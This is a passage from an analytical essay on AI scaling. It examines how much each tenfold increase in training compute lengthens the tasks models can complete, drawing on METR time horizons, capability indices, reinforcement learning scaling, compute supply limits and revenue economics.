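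However, agents look less reliable on short tasks. Consider an agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours. With a constant failure rate, it could do nearly nine minutes of work with 99% reliability, but with k at 0.6 it could do only about 30 seconds. METR's S-shaped curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's model does, according to Ord. The data don't show which of these two curves is right. Each fitted better for seven of the language models, and Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 tasks. So the conversion from loss to task length is least certain at the high success rates that many businesses would need.

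A falling failure rate could also raise the returns to compute, depending on why it falls. Suppose the rate actually falls within each task, and more compute reduces it by the same proportion at every moment. Task length then grows as compute to the power a/k instead of a. With k at 0.6 and a at 0.155, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by 1.8, compared with 1.43 when the rate is constant.

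But Ord pointed out in his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if each task had a constant failure rate. Attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so most successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. In that case task length would still grow as compute to the power a, and the multiple would go back to 1.43. METR's data don't separate the two explanations because the longer tasks are also harder, as Hamilton notes.

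This may also be why Hamilton's falling failure rates don't contradict the rising error rates in the running-total experiment. Sinha and colleagues followed single runs step by step, while Hamilton compared success across tasks of different lengths. METR's agents could also check and fix their work.

Correcting mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. In the simple formula, a model that catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors can complete tasks ten times as long. Getting the same gain from lower loss would take enough compute to cut the error rate tenfold. But when Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their answers, this didn't fully remove self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its earlier ones are in its context.

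### Not every token matters equally

The lengths in the table of conversions are far too short. They imply that a model trained with 10^25 operations has an even chance of making a mistake within about five tokens, yet such models routinely write whole paragraphs without one. The formula fails because it assumes the model can go wrong at every token, and it treats any probability below 1 as a chance of error.

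Much of the reducible loss is harmless. A model that underestimates how often people write "large" instead of "big" has a slightly higher loss, but it can still use either word correctly. The formula also assumes that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely token will be right whenever it gives the correct one a probability above 50%, so raising that probability from 60% to 90% reduces the loss without changing the answer.

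Loss is also spread very unevenly across tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common and contributed little to the average. Most of the average therefore comes from a minority of difficult tokens. The sudden drops in loss on single tokens conflict with the assumption that every token improves at the same rate.

Success at a task depends on the loss on a few decisive tokens, such as the digits of a sum or the name of the function a program needs to call. The exponent for those tokens could be higher or lower than the average. If it were 0.30 instead of 0.155, a tenfold increase in compute would double the length of task a model could complete, but the higher exponent would barely affect the average loss.

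## What do measured capabilities do per tenfold increase?

Based on loss alone, a tenfold increase in training compute should let a model complete tasks 1.12 to 1.43 times as long. Direct comparisons of task performance with training compute show larger gains, but only a few separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements made at the same time.

### Test scores against compute

Fogelson and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 that related benchmark scores to training compute. David Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted S-shaped curves to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a few underlying factors explained much of the variation in models'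 scores. Within some model families, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

On an S-curve, the gain from a tenfold increase depends on where a model starts. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that starts at 12% would then score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% after successive increases, gaining 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points. Amodei's example of 20%, 40% and 60% looks like the middle of such a curve.

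A single benchmark is a poor guide to whether returns are steady. If it is too hard, even a large improvement barely raises the score, and if it is too easy, nearly every model gets close to full marks.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round this by joining many benchmarks together. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted the formula

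score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives an S-curve between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates.

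GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the capability scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Refitting the scale to random subsets of the benchmarks gave almost the same median rate. The researchers also checked whether companies had inflated the results by training for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies publicise than on others, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

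Epoch AI, which developed the method with Google DeepMind, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar formula, now fitted with Bayesian statistics so that each score has a range of plausible values. Epoch sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Its later analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year.

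The score gain from each index point depends on the benchmark. Epoch's documentation compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

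Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, and the points lay roughly along a straight line. This supports log-linear returns less strongly than it seems to, because scores on single benchmarks already followed S-curves in the logarithm of compute, and the formula defines capability as whatever makes scores follow an S-curve. Capability defined this way will tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If we replaced every capability with its exponential and rewrote the formula to match, the predicted scores would be identical, but the returns would appear to accelerate.

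A model's single index number does predict its scores fairly well across tests of very different difficulty, with some exceptions. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several of them do worse than predicted on a test of working out where a photograph was taken.

### Families of models with the same recipe

The slope of that line exaggerates the effect of compute, because newer models also have better algorithms and data. To hold these roughly constant, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe at four sizes. They assumed

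capability = k × ln(compute) + constant

and estimated k for each family. A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 × k, since the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3.

| Family | k | Capability gained from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 |

On average, a tenfold increase in training compute raised capabilities by a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about eight months of progress at 0.55 units a year. That would be about 9 points on Epoch's current scale, if the two scales are matched at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. When the researchers ignored families and used every model with a compute estimate, k rose to 0.22, because some of the gains from better algorithms were then attributed to compute.

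The sample has only twelve models, and the slopes differ a lot. The newest family, which includes the largest model, has the lowest slope. This could mean that returns fall as models grow, but it could equally reflect something unusual in how Meta trained that family. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low slope and were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate than of the others.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a similar comparison using task length instead of an index. They used Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They had horizons for the Llama models measured on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually measures them, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

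On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. One slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of family and test had its own starting level. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues thought this might be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the balance between parameters and text changed with size. They used the Chinchilla law to work out how much compute each model's loss would have required with the best balance. With this adjustment the fit improved to 95%, and the slope was 0.454:

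time horizon ∝ compute^0.454

A tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the time horizon 10^0.454, or about 2.8, times as long. Doubling it takes 4.6 times the compute.

Some of the flattening remained, and a curve whose slope falls as compute grows fitted slightly better still, at 97%. If that curve is right, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by less than the one before, so returns are not log-linear even on this favourable scale. The researchers say their evidence is limited because it covers only two families and shows some sign of this curvature.

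### Why tasks lengthen faster than loss predicts

Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their capability scale into time horizon, which is proportional to e^(3.69 × capability). The formula explained 85% of the variation in METR's results. For the three Llama families, it implies that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by 4.2 on average, and by 2.8 to 5.5 for individual families. The lowest figure is for Llama 3.1, so the choice of families explains much of the difference from the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues.

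| Basis of the estimate | Growth in task length from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Loss alone, exponent 0.05 | 1.12 times |
| Loss alone, exponent 0.155 | 1.43 times |
| Exponent 0.155, with a failure rate that falls during a task | 1.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from Whitfill and colleagues | 2.8 times |
| Three Llama families, converted from the capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 4.2 times |
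| OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, counting all research compute | about 10 times |

The last row comes from a chart by Whitfill and colleagues, in which OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. Much of the difference between this row and the ones above it must come from improvements in method, including better data, better post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), reinforcement learning, and letting models use more compute for each answer.

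However, these improvements can't explain why the estimates within families are higher than the ones based on loss, because the models in each family have much the same recipe and none were trained to reason at length. So the errors that ruin tasks probably become rarer faster than the average loss falls. For models to complete tasks 2.8 times as long, the error rate at decisive points would have to fall with an exponent of 0.454 if the failure rate is constant during a task, or about 0.27 if the failure rate falls during the task as Hamilton's typical results suggest. Both exponents are well above 0.155.

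Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how these two kinds of error are related. They compared models' loss on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The relationship followed a power law:

answer loss − its floor = K × (text loss − its floor)^κ

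If the reducible loss on text falls as compute to the power −a, the reducible loss on answers falls as compute to the power −aκ, which is faster when κ is greater than 1. If the loss on benchmark answers is a fair stand-in for errors on long tasks, and the failure rate is constant, then with a at 0.155, a κ of about 2.9 would account for the slope of 0.454.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the model size, context length or the training program's settings barely changed the curve, and nor did replacing the network design, even with one very different from a Transformer. Training on different text changed it substantially. Two models with the same loss on ordinary text can therefore have different abilities if one learned from more useful material.

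This means there is no universal rate for converting loss into capability. A developer who finds better training text can get more capability from the same fall in loss, and the scaling-law exponent won't show it. Most of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained had around 420 million parameters. They also included larger public models, but the result may still not carry over to the biggest ones.

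Loss on the correct answer is also easier to predict than the share of questions a model gets right. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. One model in the study never beat random guessing on a set of hard school science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell along the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that predictions of accuracy from compute are usually noisy for this kind of reason. A straight-line trend in average scores across many benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the particular task a buyer needs.

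### What a time horizon measures

METR's horizons also depend on a statistical model, although they look more concrete than an index because their unit is time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty.

METR now has 228 tasks. For 29% of them, it couldn't get a valid measurement of human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. METR's standard method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. On all twelve measures they tried, their model was better than a straight-line model at predicting success on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

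The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within this range a task that takes a person longer isn't much harder for an AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside this range, the relationship is close to a straight line.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the horizons from the standard method. METR's figures may therefore be better as a measure of general ability on its tasks than as literal lengths of time. Likewise, the 2.8-fold increase estimated by Whitfill and colleagues may represent a steady step in ability, even if it overstates or understates how much longer the tasks have become.

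METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest systems. Its longest task takes a person about 30 hours. The last system it added to its chart, in May 2026, was Claude Mythos, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR could add longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with human time at the same rate. All of METR's tasks also involve software, and Nguyen and Fithian cite research from 2026 that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

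### Progress over time is a different measurement

Charts of the best models over time show much faster progress than the comparisons within model families do. The charts don't show how much of that progress came from compute, because methods also improved during those years.

Epoch's index began rising faster even while the training compute of the best models was growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. One of its examples, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, is 0.91 units above GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. At the average slope from the Llama families, three times the compute would add only 0.18 units, about a fifth of that gap.

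Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to o3 therefore probably came from better methods rather than more training compute, so the index's steady rise of 14 or 15 points a year doesn't show that returns to training compute are good.

Compute may still deserve that credit in a broader sense, because companies find better methods by running experiments, which also use compute. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending on experimental compute alone, an assumption they acknowledge is contestable. In their model, a slowdown in compute would slow both sources of improvement. If they are right, total research compute has had much better returns than final training runs have, but each tenfold increase in it costs a company far more than a single larger run.

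### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of more pretraining (the initial training on text) without the new reasoning methods. Ho and colleagues put it 0.49 units above GPT-4, compared with the 0.28 to 0.46 expected from its tenfold increase in compute, based on the Llama families.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, came to a similar conclusion. It extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. But Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope of the three families that Ho and colleagues examined, so this trend was fairly easy to beat.

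The result looks worse after accounting for the time between the two models. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone added about 0.3 units a year at the frontier. Together with ten times the compute, those methods would have put GPT-4.5 nearly a full unit above GPT-4, about twice the actual gain. But some of them were reasoning techniques that GPT-4.5 didn't use, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall is due to pretraining.

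GPT-4.5's reputation also suffered from comparison with a smaller rival. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). On the general scale, GPT-4.5 is slightly ahead, 2.09 to 1.97. So a tenfold increase in compute could produce the expected gain in average ability and still leave a company behind in the skill its customers wanted most.

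### GPT-5 and after

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, a larger gain than GPT-4.5 had made over GPT-4. Yet Epoch judges that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue this pattern.

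Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a much more effective use of compute. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. A developer could add about 2% to its total compute and get a benefit that would once have required tripling the total. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it says this figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

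Post-training can't keep delivering such gains for little extra compute, because the compute it uses is growing quickly, by tenfold every four months according to one estimate that Epoch cites. Epoch thought that this pace could continue for little more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seem to be no public estimates of training compute for it or for the other closed frontier models of 2026.

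Even the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 depends on which compute is counted. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, while OpenAI's spending on compute for all research and training was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Ho and colleagues think it possible that o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5 this way. If so, some of the benefit of GPT-4.5's pretraining would appear in the scores of later models, but the compute used for that pretraining would not be included in their totals.

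Compute figures for the newest models would be of limited help because the models' scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of about 156, with a plausible range from 152 to 163, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, with a range from 158 to 169. Each range is about 11 points wide, more than the roughly 9 points gained per tenfold increase in compute in the Llama families.

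## How many tenfold increases are left, and are they worth buying?

A forecaster needs to know how long each tenfold increase in compute takes, even if every increase brings the same gain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years, compared with 1.7 years at fourfold a year.

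Costs have risen more slowly than compute, by about 3.5-fold a year, because the amount of computation a dollar's worth of chips can do grows 1.49-fold each year. Each tenfold increase in compute has therefore raised costs roughly sixfold.

### The same exponent with different dates

The table below shows when a developer would complete three more tenfold increases, starting at the end of 2026.

| Yearly growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Years per tenfold increase | Third tenfold increase |
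|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training runs since 2020 | 1.4 | Spring 2031 |
| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 | End of 2031 |
| 2.5-fold | AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | Mid-2034 |
| 1.49-fold | Better chips on a flat budget | 5.8 | Spring 2044 |

With an exponent of 0.155, the developer removes 66% of the reducible loss in every row. The date moves by 13 years.

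Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, makes the same point with an exponent of 0.048 and no floor. Lu holds electric power constant and assumes that efficiency, the compute obtained from each unit of energy, doubles γ times a year. After t years the loss is

L(t) = L₀ × (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^−0.048

where L₀ is the loss after the first year's compute. Removing 32% of the loss takes about 3,000 times the starting compute. If efficiency doubles every two years, that takes about 20 years, and if it doubles every six months, about six. If efficiency never improves, it takes about 3,000 years.

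Whitfill and colleagues modelled the effect of a slowdown in compute growth, assuming that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute stays near its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In their model, this delays AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

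### Who can supply more compute, and who can pay

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. A few companies can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose their share starts at 20% and they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's total.

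The industry would struggle to speed up. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To sustain fourfold growth in compute, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect compute growth to stop suddenly, though, because even flat spending would keep adding chips.

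Construction is also slow. A gigawatt data centre, which uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year. A developer that wants faster growth will have to spread its training across several sites.

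Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that a company spending less than $30 million could rent chips almost immediately, while a data centre and power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years to build. That is longer than the 1.4 years a tenfold increase has taken, so companies have to commit to the next increase before they know what the last one achieved.

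Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, but that can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

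Chip production may allow more tenfold increases in training compute than budgets do. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip factories could support a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 operations. GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10^26, so that would allow between 2.7 and 4.4 further tenfold increases. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, puts the cost of one of the largest new training sites, in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion, and the growth in the cost of such systems at 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, an equivalent site two years later would cost between $120 billion and $155 billion.

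Text is harder to assess. Under the Chinchilla recipe, three tenfold increases in compute need between 30 and 45 times as much text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that finding enough data for such runs will be difficult, but possible with synthetic data and data other than text. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* asked what a model would really learn if the extra text were mostly low-quality or repetitive, even if the model's loss kept falling. We can't answer this from a scaling law, because it describes what happens when a model gets more text of much the same kind.

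Forecasts of a slowdown have come too early before. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's warning, wrote in an earlier report that the growth in compute could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun. Chip supply can also rise quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the fivefold trend is uncertain for the latest models, because Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

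### Can better algorithms change the exponent?

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips. A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would give a tenfold increase in effective compute every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy.

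This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. Ord holds that better algorithms lower the constant in the scaling law without changing the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against both in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

The researchers trained three kinds of small model, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The first was an LSTM, the leading design for language before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The other two were Transformers, one with early-style components and one with modern ones. For each kind, the researchers tuned the learning rate, took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the results.

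| Design | Exponent | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% | 31,000 times |
| Early-style Transformer | 0.089 | 19% | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |

Ord is nearly right about the changes made to the Transformer since 2017, which barely moved the exponent. But the Transformer itself had a clearly larger exponent than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with scale. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

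C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

The ratio between the two budgets therefore grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

If a second invention of this kind raised the modern exponent by the same proportion, to 0.129, halving the reducible loss would take about 215 times the compute instead of 1,700. Nobody can schedule such an invention, and it might look unimpressive in a small test because most of its advantage appears at large scale.

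Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated that algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 3,360 since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute, the Transformer and the Chinchilla recommendation to train on more text. The second helps large runs more than small ones without changing the exponent. At 10^16 operations, algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

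The 3,360 figure is rough. The largest Transformer in the experiments used around 2 × 10^17 operations, and the extrapolation extends to about 65,000 times that. If the gap between the exponents varies by 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at 10^16 operations. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning.

If the finding is right, much of what looks like steady yearly improvement in algorithms comes from growing budgets. In the paper's example, modern models trained with ever more compute become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs but don't improve compared with standard Transformers. Each tenfold increase would then take longer than the forum post's 1.6 years, and nearly seven years if only hardware kept improving. That is a pessimistic limit, because the study leaves out better training text, reinforcement learning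 and everything invented after 2023.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

When growth in pretraining slowed, companies turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason for longer before answering, known as inference scaling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

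The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the slope for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Matching a 10-fold increase in inference compute takes a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and matching a 100-fold increase takes a 10,000-fold increase. Ord found a similar slope for o3, whose score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute.

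Early on, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total because the starting amount was tiny. In Ord's example, such an increase takes total training compute from 1.01 times the pretraining compute to 1.1 times. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord estimated that a further gain as large as the step between GPT generations would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is infeasible.

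Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In one experiment, at much lower compute, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. If the slope also doubled at the frontier, scaling reinforcement learning would be as effective as scaling inference in Ord's comparison, so his factor of 10,000 could be far too high for current methods.

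Epoch also disputed how long extra reasoning stays expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. This helps customers who can wait, but anyone who wants the best available model still pays the initial price. Epoch adds that some of these savings come from smaller models, which can be brittle outside benchmarks.

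In the February 2026 forum thread (*Tremlett and Ord*), Ord saw a little more room to scale than he had in October. He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown companies could afford a run of that size. So he expected only a bit of slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His forecast that the tailwind from scaling would halve was a rough one. When West asked whether it would halve again with each generation, Ord said he meant that scaling had been a big deal and would be perhaps half as big a deal from now on.

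Benchmarks might not show the slowdown he expects. Scores on a test that ignores cost will keep rising if companies spend more on each answer. And reinforcement learning mostly improves tasks whose results a computer can check, so scores on those tasks may rise faster than ability on other tasks.

Ord accepts that new kinds of scaling could prove him wrong. Reasoning models are the best precedent, since they arrived as pretraining was slowing and Epoch's capability index rose faster afterwards. Large groups of agents working at once may be another new kind of scaling. Ord has since written about two "extremely capable swarms" at OpenAI, one with 1,200 agents, and asked how their abilities grow as more agents join. These few cases make a new form of scaling plausible, but they don't show that it will arrive on time or cost less.

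AI could also speed up research on AI. Ord writes that companies increasingly use it this way, and that under certain conditions the feedback could produce an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities escalate rapidly. The main model that Whitfill and colleagues use rules this out, but in an appendix they count labour as well as experimental compute:

growth in algorithms = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth in experimental compute + α × growth in labour]

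Here α is the weight on labour. The ratio λ/β converts growth in research effort into growth in algorithmic efficiency, and it is smaller when new ideas quickly become harder to find. If AI systems supply the labour, labour can keep growing after the supply of chips slows, but this helps much less if α is small. The LSTM experiments are one reason to think α might be small, because finding an algorithm that helps only at large scale requires large experiments, however many researchers are looking for it.

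### Does revenue grow with compute?

Tenfold increases are worth buying if they earn more than they cost. The OpenAI post that West brought into the debate was *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). In it, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion, then to more than $20 billion. She said the company firmly believed that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

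If revenue is proportional to compute to the power b, a 10-fold rise in revenue and a 9.5-fold rise in compute give

b = ln(10) / ln(9.5) = 1.02

Ord found this exponent near 1 hard to believe in his thread with Tremlett. He suggested that revenue was paying for compute, and thought OpenAI might have set its prices so that revenue kept up with investment. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

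The exponent is less surprising than it looks, because gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's chips grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. That 17-fold growth gives an exponent of about 0.8.

More importantly, Friar was counting compute used to serve customers as well as to train models. A hotel chain that triples its rooms and fills them will roughly triple its revenue, even if the rooms are no better. Similarly, an exponent near 1 could just mean that OpenAI had customers waiting. It doesn't measure what a better model is worth, which was West's question.

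According to Epoch, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, while its quarterly spending on compute was due to double between the first and second quarters. This supports West's suspicion that value can grow faster than cost, though Epoch calls the pace almost certainly unsustainable. Friar herself spoke of a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies get from it (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). If so, revenue may also lag behind capability.

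The answer to West's question depends on whether each tenfold increase in compute adds more income than it costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and earns $10 billion from the model after all other costs. Suppose also that each tenfold increase multiplies the training cost by six and the length of tasks the model can complete by 2.8 (based on the slope Whitfill and colleagues found), and that income rises in proportion to task length. The first increase adds $5 billion in cost and $18 billion in income. The second adds $30 billion in cost and $50 billion in income. The third adds $180 billion in cost but only $141 billion in income, so the developer should stop after two.

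For income to keep pace with cost indefinitely, a model that can do tasks twice as long would have to be worth about 3.3 times as much. It may be, if it can take on whole projects that models limited to shorter tasks can't, which is close to Altman's claim that value grows much faster than intelligence. But competition may keep its value below that level if other companies soon offer the same ability for less.

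### What short and long timelines need

Short timelines require compute to keep growing fast until very capable systems arrive, or something else to drive progress once that growth stops. So far, spending has grown fast enough. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario with very short timelines, assumed $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is already close to $1 trillion. The assumptions for the years after 2027 are harder to meet, because spending would have to more than double each year, or AI would have to improve its own algorithms without a matching increase in chips.

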